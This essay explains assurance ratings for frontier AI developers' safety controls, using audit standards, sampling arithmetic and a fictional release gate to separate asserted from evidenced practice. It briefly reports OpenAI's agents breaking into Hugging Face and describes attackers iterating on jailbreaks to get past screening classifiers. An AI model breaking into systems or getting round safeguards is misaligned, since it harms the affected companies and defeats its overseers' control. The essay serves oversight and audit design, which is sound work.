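# Assurance ratings for AI safety controls: telling evidenced practice from asserted practice

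## Safety controls, claims about them and the purpose of a rating

An assurance rating is a grade that an assessor issues after examining a company, summarizing what they concluded about one or more of its controls. Financial auditors and information-security assessors have long issued similar conclusions. In artificial intelligence they are new, and they mainly concern the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies publish long documents about how they keep their models from causing serious harm. A rating is meant to help people outside the company judge how far they can rely on those documents.

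A control is a measure a developer uses to reduce a risk, such as software, a locked door, a committee, or a rule about who must approve an action. Four kinds matter most here.

One kind of safety control governs the decision to release a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for approving relevant development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, adds a commitment to hold back any model whose remaining risk is too high and to document why the company finds the risk of a released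 model acceptable.

Other controls protect model weights, the numbers set during a model's training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without the safeguards the developer built around it. OpenAI lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person and detailed logs. Anthropic's page of changes to its policy (2026) still has a longer list of plans from October 2024, including temporary access rights, hardware keys and sweeps of the premises for listening devices.

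Misuse safeguards sit between the model and its users. In the same plans, Anthropic described classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), slower monitoring of the traffic afterwards, and a procedure for patching newly found "jailbreaks", the tricks users employ to get past the screening. Incident response covers what happens after something goes wrong. Under OpenAI's plan, staff judge an event's severity, contain it, look for the root cause and work out whether the law requires a report.

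### What outsiders can see

Misuse safeguards are the most visible safety controls, because anyone with an account can ask a model for something dangerous and see whether it refuses. But users can't see the slower monitoring, and versions of the model for internal use or particular customers may have different guardrails.

Outsiders cannot see weight protection working and often do not learn when it fails. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that at least two leading developers have had research secrets stolen, and they think it likely that many similar cases have not been made public. Outsiders can see incident response only if the incident itself becomes public. The only public trace of a release decision is the release, which does not show whether the responsible officer read the test results before or after it.

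When developers release a new model, they usually publish a "system card", a report that includes some test results. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that the cards can give little detail about how the company reached those results. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that "transparency is quite poor overall right now". According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators get only the access that ordinary users have.

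Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Anthropic says it may redact its published risk reports, mainly to meet legal duties and to protect intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The public-safety reason is clearest for the protection of model weights. Anthropic's 2024 plans included decoys, such as fake model weights, to catch intruders, who could avoid the decoys if their locations were published. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions commercially sensitive facts about computing power and training.

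However, a company can give the same reasons for hiding an awkward finding. The Financial Express opinion piece *Question mark over AI giants' audits* distinguishes protecting technical details from protecting a company from embarrassment. Few would object to that distinction, but people disagree about who should apply it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports reactions to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Outside evaluators could publish their findings, and the company could redact sensitive material but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks a company that reserves such a right has already failed on safety. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, expects redactions to become a political and commercial matter.

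Chiodo's position seems too strong for weight protection, where full disclosure would help thieves. It is more convincing for release decisions. Safety tests may contain dangerous material, but the date an officer signed them would not help an attacker, so a developer that refuses to show an assessor even that date needs a reason other than security.

### A release gate, asserted and evidenced

A fictional developer updates its models about 400 times a year, or once or twice every working day. It says it has a release gate, a rule that no update goes live until a named officer has signed off on completed safety tests.

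The claim is short, but it holds only if several conditions are met in all 400 cases. The tests must be complete, and the officer, rather than a deputy or a script, must sign before the release.

A control is an asserted practice as long as outsiders know of it only because the developer says that it exists or works. The gate is still an asserted practice if the developer repeats the claim in a published framework, or if the officer sincerely describes the routine to an assessor in detail. A copy of the internal policy is evidence that somebody wrote the rule down, but the document would look the same at a company where the officer signs each week's updates after they have gone live.

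The gate becomes an evidenced practice when someone other than its owner has examined records, observations or tests that show it exists or works. An assessor might choose some updates from the list in the system that puts them live, and find for each one a complete set of test results, the officer's dated signature and a later go-live time. Brundage and colleagues suggest material of this sort, such as release checklists, escalation logs and decision records, and pair it with staff interviews so that assessors learn how a company makes decisions in practice as well as on paper. Records of refusals would be especially informative. If the officer has never held back any of 400 updates, the signatures alone do not show whether the updates were all fine or the signature is a formality.

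There are ordinary reasons to expect companies' practice to differ from their written rules. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Lapses also happen in good faith. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days past the three-month interval in its own policy, and judged that this and a few other lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders know about the delay from Anthropic's own report, so it is also an asserted fact, though a fairly believable one, since companies have little motive to invent lapses.

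A gate can also fail because of how its terms are defined, even if the officer runs it perfectly. Brundage and colleagues point out that loosening a filter or connecting a new tool can change what people are able to do with a system without changing the underlying model. If the fictional developer does not count such changes as "model updates", they bypass the gate and the developer's public statement is still true.

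The distinction between asserted and evidenced practice already matters in real contracts. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms on which Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, began working inside OpenAI in November 2026. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. A practice that OpenAI attests to is still asserted, though now formally, and would become evidenced only if Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

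### Control quality and strength of evidence

Ratings often combine how good a control is with how sure anyone can be about it. A control can be good even when there is little evidence to show it. Conversely, Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could in principle conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. Their scale, the AI Assurance Levels, grades only the confidence. The table applies this distinction to the release gate.

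| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong control** | The officer signs before every release, and an assessor has checked the records. A reader can rely on the gate for the period and the updates that the assessor covered. | The officer signs before every release, but nobody outside has seen proof. The gate does its work, yet a reader has no good grounds for counting on it. |
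| **Weak control** | An assessor has found updates that went live unsigned. A reader knows of the fault and can demand a repair, ask for better terms or go elsewhere. | Updates go live unsigned and nobody outside knows. A reader who takes the developer's word relies on a check that does not happen. |

An outside reader needs strong evidence to tell a good safety control from a bad one. A low grade for evidence therefore doesn't show whether the control is good or bad, but it is a reason to ask for records.

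A single score doesn't show whether a control is weak or just poorly evidenced. Suppose a rating gives the release gate two points out of four. The assessor may have examined the gate closely and found that updates bypass it. Or the gate may be excellent, but the developer may not have shown anyone evidence of that. An insurer can price a known fault, but would be guessing if it priced the undocumented gate the same way.

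Weak evidence also harms the market as a whole. Careful developers pay for their controls, but Brundage and colleagues observe that less careful ones can make similar claims more cheaply. Buyers who cannot tell them apart have no reason to pay extra for real controls.

Control quality and evidence are not fully independent. A developer that keeps no record of sign-offs will have trouble noticing a missing one, so poor records are sometimes a weakness in the control itself. Well-supported findings that a control is poor are probably rarer in published ratings than within companies because, as Brundage and colleagues explain, audits of AI developers allow the company to fix problems before the results are published.

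### Who uses ratings, and why demand rose in 2026

Customers are the most obvious users of a rating. A hospital or ministry that builds on someone else's model can rarely inspect the developer, but it can use a shared independent assessment instead.

Insurers have a greater need for a rating. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re insures against errors by AI models up to $50 million, while specialist insurers put potential liabilities in the tens, if not hundreds, of billions. Insurers often base such policies on simulations of how frequently a model errs, which amounts to a "de facto audit" of the technology. Such an audit covers how the model behaves but would not show whether an officer signed anything.

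An insurance policy signals to investors that an outside party has looked at the risk, and Hindustan Times found that the stock-market listings Anthropic and OpenAI were planning had drawn attention to gaps in insurance cover. OpenAI uses its governance framework to meet disclosure duties under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, so regulators in both places have reason to ask whether the company follows it. The wider public is a more diffuse audience. Beinsure's *86% of Americans back independent AI safety standards* (2026) takes its headline figure from a Quinnipiac poll, but support for standards doesn't show that people would read assessors' reports.

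Demand rose in 2026 largely because controls failed in public. Over the summer, it emerged that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions that followed. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company's work on safeguards had become more urgent because of the breach and early signs that its forthcoming Astra model might cross its highest threshold for cyber risk. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the breach just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

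AI developers have begun to give outside assessors access, partly to honour a White House accord of September 2026 in which they promised independent scrutiny. Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access broadly comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. When Anthropic took on the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were as yet no standards for what access such evaluators should have or how they should report their findings.

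## How an assessor tests whether a control is real

AI evaluators have no agreed standards yet, but the auditors of company accounts have detailed ones. In the United States these come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. The board wrote them for financial controls, such as a manager's approval of large payments. The fictional developer's release gate also requires approval before an action, so most of the auditors' method applies to it.

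An assessor testing the gate would first establish what the developer claims, then consider whether the gate would work if everyone followed it. The assessor would next check whether the gate exists and whether staff used it all year. This order saves effort, since there is little point in sampling signatures if the rules let half of all updates bypass the gate.

### Stating the claim

The developer's one-sentence claim about the gate leaves several terms undefined. An assessor has to know whether a changed filter counts as an update, which tests make up the full set, who signs when the officer is away, and whether urgent repairs are exempt. Suppose the developer answers that filter changes count, one named deputy may sign, and urgent repairs are not exempt. One unsigned filter change in March would then prove the claim false.

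The assessor also needs a complete list of the year's updates, preferably from the system that puts them live, which should include any that skipped the gate. Those updates left no form in the officer's files, so every form sampled from there will carry a signature. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard on audit evidence, requires auditors who rely on information that a company produced to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the company's controls over them. For the gate, this could mean comparing the list with server records that the release team can't edit.

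### Judging the design

A control's design is effective if the control would reduce the risk when staff carry it out as described. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing a company's internal controls, auditors judging the design assume that the people operating the control have the authority and competence they need. They check separately whether the actual operators do.

An officer could follow the release rule perfectly and still let a dangerous update through, either because the tests do not cover the danger or because the officer sees too little of the results. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), issued after inspections found faults in how audit firms tested controls, deals at length with controls that consist of one person reviewing something. It advises auditors to look at how much detail the reviewer sees and how large a discrepancy must be before the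 reviewer investigates. For example, an officer who receives one average score for forty safety tests may not notice a sharp drop in the score on the biological weapons test.

Auditors usually judge a control's design with a walkthrough. They follow one transaction from its origin to the company's books, using the same documents and systems as the staff, and question people at each step. An assessor could follow one model update in the same way, from an engineer's first request until it goes live. The assessor will probably learn more by asking what happens when a test crashes on a Friday evening than by asking how the process works.

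A walkthrough also confirms that the gate is in place, since it shows that the form and the officer exist and that at least one update went through the process. According to the PCAOB, a walkthrough might even be enough to show that a low-risk control operates effectively. It would be weak evidence for a gate meant to stop dangerous models, because the other 399 updates could have been handled differently.

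### Ranking the evidence

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. The table extends this order to the kinds of evidence an assessor might get about the release gate.

| Evidence, from weak to strong | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
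| Oral statement by the officer | Tells the assessor where to look | The officer may describe the rule and not the habit |
| Written representation by the developer | Makes a named person answerable for the claim | Comes from the same source as the oral statement |
| Policy document | Shows the intended design | Looks the same whether or not anyone follows it |
| Direct observation of a sign-off | Shows that the gate worked at least once | People may take more care while someone watches |
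| Records of past sign-offs | Cover days when no assessor was present | A signature may be a formality |
| Repeating the officer's review | Shows whether the review reached the right answer | Takes time and expertise |
| Continuous logs of all releases and sign-offs | Cover every update | Depend on who can edit the logs |

The bottom of the ranking is the least controversial part. Under both PCAOB standards, an auditor cannot conclude that a control is effective just by asking the company's staff. The international auditing standards have similar rules for inquiry (ISA 500) and written representations (ISA 580). Auditors must obtain written representations but cannot base a conclusion on them alone. A signed statement may discourage lying because it can have legal consequences for the signer, but it does little to prevent sincere mistakes, such as an officer wrongly believing that the deputy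 checks everything.

More statements of the same kind don't help much either. The PCAOB warns that auditors cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of it. If ten colleagues repeat the officer's account, the assessor learns that the account is well known within the company but gains little evidence that it is true.

Watching a control ranks below reading about it in a file, because an observation covers only the moment when it takes place and people may act differently when watched. An assessor who watches two sign-offs has seen half of one percent of the year's updates. But the order holds only "ordinarily", and I would not expect it to hold for some questions. For example, a file can't show whether the officer read the results or scrolled past them.

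The PCAOB does not rank logs separately, and their strength as evidence varies a great deal. Auditors trust company data more when the company has effective controls over it, and they trust evidence they obtained themselves more than evidence obtained through someone else. A log that the assessor exports directly is therefore stronger evidence than a spreadsheet from the developer. If the engineers who release updates can also edit the log, it is not much stronger than their own claims.

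Information-security assessors sort their methods differently. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, provides procedures for assessing organisations that hold sensitive government data. Like NIST's SP 800-53A for federal systems, it divides the work into examining, interviewing and testing. Testing means making the control act and comparing the result with what should happen. To test the release gate, an assessor could ask an engineer to push a harmless, unsigned update and see whether the system refuses it. This gives strong evidence if software enforces the gate, but it is useless if the gate is only something staff do by habit.

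PCAOB staff wrote that checking for a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review works. In their example, four branch controllers compare their expenses each month with last year's figures and a forecast, then discuss large differences with the finance chief. To test this review, the auditor obtains the figures a controller used in selected months, repeats the comparison and checks whether the same differences stand out. The auditor also reads summaries of the meetings to learn what the finance chief did about the differences.

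An assessor of the release gate could take the original test results for an update, decide independently whether they meet the developer's thresholds, and compare that decision with the officer's. If the results missed a threshold and the officer signed anyway, the review failed even though the signature is genuine.

### Operation over a period

Operating effectiveness is whether staff carried out the control consistently over a stated period. Customers of cloud companies will know the distinction between design and operation from SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm examines a service provider's controls over security and related matters. A Type 1 report covers the description and design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six months or a year, and lists the accountants' tests and results.

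The PCAOB makes the same distinction for reports on financial controls at outside service providers. If a report contains no tests of the controls, auditors may not treat it as evidence that the controls operated effectively. Likewise, a Type 1 report on the release gate would not show whether anyone used the gate the following week.

AI developers already publish security certifications of this kind. But Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that outside assurance extends to developers' governance or to compliance with their safety frameworks. A reader who sees "SOC 2" on a developer's website should therefore check the report's type, the period it covers and its list of controls, which probably doesn't include the release gate.

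Financial auditors can count a control as effective despite occasional deviations over the period, because it was never meant to provide complete certainty. The fictional developer makes a stricter claim, that *no* update goes live unsigned. If one update in 400 went live unsigned, the gate might still be effective by an auditor's standard, but the public statement would be false. An assessor should report both findings.

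### How many updates to check

Suppose the assessor picks updates at random and finds every one in order. If a share *p* of all updates skipped the gate, each random pick has a chance of 1 − *p* of being in order, and *n* picks have a chance of (1 − *p*)^*n* of all being in order. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

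For a sample of 25 updates, the bound is about 11%, or roughly 45 of the year's 400 updates. For 59, it is just under 5%, or roughly 20 updates. The exact bounds are slightly lower because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of updates rather than 400. The true number of failures may well be zero, since the bound is only the highest failure rate at which a clean sample would be unsurprising.

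These guarantees are weak for the amount of work they require. If the assessor finds a single unsigned update among the 59, the bound rises to nearly 8%. To bring it back under 5%, the assessor would have to expand the sample to 93 and find no more failures.

Assessors do not always need to sample. The PCAOB mentions that auditors can check every case when they can automate the procedure. A short script could compare the sign-off time with the go-live time for all 400 updates. The assessor could then repeat the officer's review, which takes longer, for a few dozen of them.

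### When a clean sample misleads

The formula gives every update equal weight, but the dangerous ones may be few. Suppose four of the 400 updates are major new models, and the developer, under pressure to launch, skips the gate for those four. The failure rate is only 1%, well inside the bound, even though the gate failed for the updates where it mattered most. A random sample of 59 updates has a 53% chance of containing none of the four, and a sample of 25 has a 77% chance.

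To fix this, the assessor would need to check all four major releases and a random sample of the others. PCAOB standards let auditors select items that are unusual or especially risky, but don't let them project the results onto the rest.

Some controls operate too rarely to sample. A developer may use its plan for stolen model weights once in five years, or never. A year without an incident doesn't show that the plan works. Similarly, PCAOB staff say that auditors who find no errors in the accounts cannot infer from this that a control is effective. They have to test the control directly. For an incident plan, that probably means a rehearsal.

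Attackers cause a different problem, because they don't choose their requests at random. A classifier that blocks 59 out of 59 harmful requests on an assessor's list may have a low failure rate for requests like those. But an attacker can try thousands of variations, keep the one that works and share it. The classifier's failure rate for that request is then close to 100%, regardless of the sample result. Employees who want to avoid a control can adapt too, if they learn which updates the assessor tends to check. The PCAOB wants auditors to vary their tests of a company's sites from year to year, and assessors of AI developers have at least as much reason to vary theirs.

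Finally, a sample is evidence only about the system the assessor drew it from. The PCAOB lets auditors rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control only if they verify that the control hasn't changed and the company has effective controls over changes to its software. Even then, they must eventually test it again. An unchanged control can still stop working when its surroundings change. The board gives the example of a program designed for files that contain only positive amounts, which fails once negative ones appear. A classifier trained on typed requests could fail similarly when the developer adds voice input.

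A release gate that depends on an officer may still work with a new model, since the routine stays the same. But the tests behind it may no longer be adequate, because a more capable model can have dangers that nobody wrote a test for. An assessor who examined the gate in spring would need to find out by autumn what had changed. The board's inspectors criticised firms that had tested high-risk controls months before the year's end and then only asked whether anything had changed.

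### Internal audit at AI developers

Much of this work could happen inside the company. An internal audit department examines a company's controls and reports to the board of directors, so it does not answer to the managers whose work it checks. Banks and listed companies commonly have one. Gomez and colleagues worked out what such a department could examine at a leading AI developer, and at which of three levels.

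| Level | What internal auditors would examine | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reveal dangerous capabilities, and whether classifiers block harmful output under attack | Fast | High |
| System | Whether monitoring detects misuse, whether staff can contain incidents, and who can reach the model weights | Moderately fast | Medium |
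| Governance | Who may approve a release, how staff raise concerns, and whether decisions take the risks into account | Slowly | Low |

The release gate belongs to the governance level, which is the cheapest to audit but also the level where auditors can most easily lose track of what the technology is doing. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. The company had risk registers and incident policies on file and might have passed an audit of its paperwork, even though it had left known software flaws unrepaired.

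Several of the proposed tests would expose a gate that is documented but mostly not enforced. Auditors would look for documented cases in which the safety framework stopped or changed a release, and for releases that went ahead despite unresolved objections in the committee's minutes. Another test compares the cryptographic fingerprint of the safety-tested model with that of the model in use. The officer's signature can't establish that the two match, because the officer may have signed honest results for a slightly different model.

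Gomez and colleagues argue that auditors can judge only a control's design from policies and procedures. To judge how it operates, auditors also need interviews, incident records and internal messages, and for technical controls, logs or access to the model. Because this material is sensitive, Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms without outside network connections, and access that expires after a set time.

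The paper's preferred arrangement is for a chief auditor employed by the developer to bring in outside specialists. Company staff can then handle the most sensitive material, while the outsiders add expertise and some independence. It suggests auditing governance annually and models more often, with a quick review of six to eight weeks after a surprise. The paper is a design with invented examples of audit plans and findings. It reports no trial of the tests on a developer, so we can only guess how much friction they would cause at a company that releases something every day.

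An internal audit gives the board evidence that the control's owner did not produce. It may give outsiders less, because if the developer merely announces that its internal auditors were satisfied with the gate, the public has only the developer's assertion about the audit.

### A security score of 104 that should have been −142

The public rarely learns both what a company asserted about its controls and what a reviewer found. One exception comes from the US defence department, whose contractors must meet 110 NIST security requirements if they handle certain sensitive but unclassified information.

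The Department of Defense's *NIST Requirement Notice* includes the scoring method, which dates from 2020. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses points for each unmet requirement. It loses 5 points for a gap, such as failing to restrict access to authorised users, that could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of data. It loses 3 points for a gap with a confined effect and 1 point for a minor one. A contractor that met none of the requirements would score −203.

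A partly implemented measure normally counts as missing, even if the contractor has rolled it out to three-quarters of its staff. The exceptions are encryption and multi-factor authentication, where the assessor deducts 3 points instead of 5 for a partial solution. The assessor works from the contractor's written security plan and cannot produce a score without one.

Each score also carries a label for the confidence it deserves:

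- **Low:** The contractor scored itself.
- **Medium:** Trained department staff read the security plan and looked for descriptions that might not satisfy the requirements.
- **High:** Department staff also checked that the measures were in place, using evidence such as recent scans and equipment lists, or a demonstration.

The labels follow the order of the tests on the release gate fairly closely. A low-confidence score means the practice is asserted. A medium score also requires a check of the design, although a contractor could pass that check with a well-written but false plan. A high score also requires evidence that the controls exist, but even then the method is closer to a single thorough inspection than to a test of operation over a year.

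MORSECORP, a Massachusetts software company with Army and Air Force contracts, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021, 6 points short of full marks. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, an outside cybersecurity consultant told the company in July 2022 that the score was actually −142, which is 252 points short. No requirement is worth more than 5 points, and most are worth less, so a shortfall that large means the company had failed more than half of the 110 requirements.

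The same strict marking applied when the company scored itself, though it may explain some of the difference, because half-finished measures earn no points. MORSECORP also admitted that, until February 2023, it had not fully implemented all the required controls, including some whose absence could lead to significant exploitation of its network.

MORSECORP did not correct its score when it heard from the consultant. Its head of security sued as a whistleblower in January 2023 (Foley & Lardner, 2025). The company updated the score that June, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower received $851,000. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first under the False Claims Act based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessment produced a lower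 one.

The department's low-confidence label for MORSECORP's self-assessed score of 104 was accurate throughout. But every contractor that scored itself had the same label, including those that had done so carefully, so nobody could use it to identify MORSECORP. One case cannot show how common such gaps are, but it does show how large they can get when the same people run the controls and score them.

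The department had planned to require more outside checks from November 2026 under a newer certification programme, CMMC, but suspended the plan in July. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* leave contractors to assess themselves, with government-led assessments in selected cases. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* reports that small suppliers had complained of long waits for auditors and costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

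MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department cited estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. If those figures are right, self-assessment still costs most of what an outside assessment does.

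## What the levels of an assurance scale measure

The US defence department scores a contractor's controls and separately labels how thoroughly anyone has checked them. Most assurance scales have only one grade, which describes either the controls or how thoroughly they were checked, depending on the scale.

Suppose an assessor gives the fictional developer's release gate the grade "limited assurance". Some readers would conclude that the assessor made a brief check and found nothing wrong, and others that the assessor checked properly and found serious weaknesses. Each reading is correct for some official scales. A reader should ask for a more thorough check in the first case and ask the developer to repair the gate in the second.

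### Scales of the assessor's confidence

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets standards that accountants use in many countries. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) applies to checks on anything other than past financial figures, which could include a company's carbon emissions or a release gate. The standard has two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited, and the terms of the engagement specify which one applies.

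The levels differ in how much risk the assessor accepts of giving a wrong conclusion when the information is materially misstated, meaning wrong enough to matter to the people who rely on it. The table applies the two levels to the release gate. Its row on work is only an illustration, because the standard leaves the choice of procedures largely to the assessor's judgement.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
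|---|---|---|
| Risk of a wrong conclusion | Acceptable in the circumstances, but higher than for reasonable assurance | Acceptably low |
| Work on the gate | Interviews, one walkthrough and the sign-off forms for a few updates | A complete list of updates, a comparison of all sign-off and go-live times, and a repeat of the officer's review for a few dozen updates |
| Form of a clean conclusion | Nothing came to the assessor's attention to suggest that the developer's statement is materially wrong | In the assessor's opinion, the statement is correct in all material respects |

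The conclusion for limited assurance is roundabout because the work behind it can't support a direct one. An assessor who has read five sign-off forms can truthfully report that nothing looked wrong, but has no basis for an opinion that the gate worked all year. An assessor who comes across a possible material misstatement during limited work still has to investigate further.

Limited assurance must raise readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential", but it can reach any level short of reasonable assurance. Two limited-assurance reports can therefore rest on very different amounts of work, so readers need to look at the basis for the conclusion, which the standard requires assessors to describe. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), which explains the same two levels for sustainability reports, calls reasonable assurance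 high but not absolute.

The IAASB puts no number on either level, but invented numbers show how a level should affect a reader. Let *q* be the chance, in the reader's view, that the developer's claim about its gate is false, and let *m* be the chance that the assessor would miss a false claim. If assessors never fault a true claim, the chance that the claim is false after a clean report is:

*q* × *m* / (*q* × *m* + 1 − *q*)

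If limited assurance work misses 40% of false claims and reasonable assurance work misses 5%, a reader who starts with a 20% suspicion that a claim is false should end at about 9% after a clean limited report and about 1% after a clean reasonable one. A reader who starts at 60% should end at about 38% or 7%, respectively, so a clean limited report still leaves a distrustful reader with a lot of doubt. The level of assurance describes only the miss rate, *m*. The starting suspicion has to come from elsewhere, such as the developer's record.

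A level of confidence also means little without benchmarks to judge against, which accountants call criteria. Shea Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that people who assess AI should adopt the IAASB's standard and stop redesigning its levels and reports. Brown works for BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, so he isn't neutral, but his example is useful. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the largest online platforms, at the level of reasonable assurance. Most of the requirements concerned procedures, which the big accounting firms coped with. There were hardly any criteria for the behaviour of the algorithms themselves, so each firm had to develop its own.

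Two firms could therefore both give reasonable assurance about similar algorithms and mean different things by it. The release gate mostly avoids this problem because the developer's own rule supplies the criterion. An assessor can check whether the officer signed before each release. Judging whether the model was safe enough to release is much harder, and a higher level of assurance doesn't determine what "safe enough" means.

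### Scales of how good the controls are

Internal auditors in UK government departments instead grade the department's arrangements for governance, risk management and control, using four opinions that range from substantial to unsatisfactory. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has a similar scale for how well organisations handle personal data.

| | Government internal auditors | ICO |
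|---|---|---|
| Best | **Substantial:** the arrangements are adequate and effective | **High:** procedures are in place and deliver compliance, with only limited scope for improvement |
| | **Moderate:** some improvements would make the arrangements more adequate and effective | **Reasonable:** there is some scope for improvement |
| | **Limited:** significant weaknesses mean that the arrangements could be, or could become, inadequate and ineffective | **Limited:** there is considerable scope for improvement |
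| Worst | **Unsatisfactory:** fundamental weaknesses mean that the arrangements are inadequate and ineffective, or likely to fail | **Very limited:** there is a substantial risk of non-compliance, and the organisation must act immediately |

Under the international standard, "limited assurance" means the assessor did less work, whereas on both UK scales it means the assessor found serious weaknesses, possibly after a great deal of work. "Reasonable" is the higher of two levels for an accountant but the second-best grade for the ICO.

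The ICO's wording makes the scales easy to confuse. Its definition of the top grade is mostly about how much the organisation still has to improve, but it begins with "a high level of assurance" that procedures are in place, which sounds like a statement about the auditor's confidence. The same kind of audit can lead to any of the four grades. According to an ICO report on police forces, its auditors read the policies and then interview staff to see how the policies work in practice.

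The scales are easiest to tell apart by when the grade is fixed. An accountant knows while planning an engagement whether it is for limited or reasonable assurance, but an internal auditor or the ICO can only choose a grade after seeing the controls.

Low ratings are fairly common on the UK scales. The law firm Ashfords reports that in one year's audits of 16 local authorities, the ICO rated none high, six limited and one very limited. Across all sectors in 2022–23, 20% of the ICO's ratings were high. These figures give some indication of the state of data protection in Britain, whereas the share of accountants' engagements that end in limited assurance would mostly show how much checking clients had paid for.

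The ICO also uses its scale when it audits AI systems, and rates each area separately. An AI developer could therefore truthfully advertise a "high assurance" rating from a regulator. That rating would cover the developer's use of personal data and wouldn't show that anyone had examined its release gate.

Some scales combine confidence and quality in one rating. A sample scale from the UK's Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, reserves "no assurance" for ineffective controls and controls whose effectiveness nobody can assess. A broken release gate and an excellent one without records could therefore get the same grade.

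*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems (2026)* uses a four-point scale that separates insufficient access from poor results. A system gets 1 if the assessor had too little access to judge it, and 2 if access was adequate but the system fell short of basic industry expectations. Better results get 3 or 4. The assessor grades each stage of the system's life, and these grades determine the overall rating, which is 1 if any stage gets a 1.

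Under these rules, a developer with a bad control gets a better rating by showing it than by hiding it. This is a sensible incentive, but ranking systems by these numbers is misleading. A system that passed at every stage except one, where the assessor lacked access, ranks below a system with proven failures at every stage. The overall 1 can also hide failures the assessor found at other stages, and readers would need the separate grades for each stage to see them.

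### The four AI Assurance Levels

The best-known scale made for leading AI developers, the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), is one of those that grade confidence. Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed the levels in a paper on frontier AI auditing, released with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 that Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, was launching the nonprofit because AI companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank that aims to make outside audits of these companies effective and universal.

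The table gives the main features of each level. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it. With black-box access, assessors can send requests to a model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities a model gives to possible next words, and white-box access lets assessors examine the whole model. Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave. Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs.

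| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Typically a few weeks | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with the option of turning off safety classifiers; the model's written reasoning; written representations; an organisation chart | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; interviews about who reports to whom | $300,000 to $600,000 |
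| **AAL-2, moderate** | At least months | Grey-box access to important systems; samples of logs; safety documents, decision records and past incidents; staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; targeted red-teaming; reading release checklists and escalation logs | $1 million or more |
| **AAL-3, high** | Several years, without a break | White-box access to all models; detailed records of computing; relevant internal messages; authority to examine anything | Automated monitoring; reviews of major decisions as the company makes them | Several million dollars a year |
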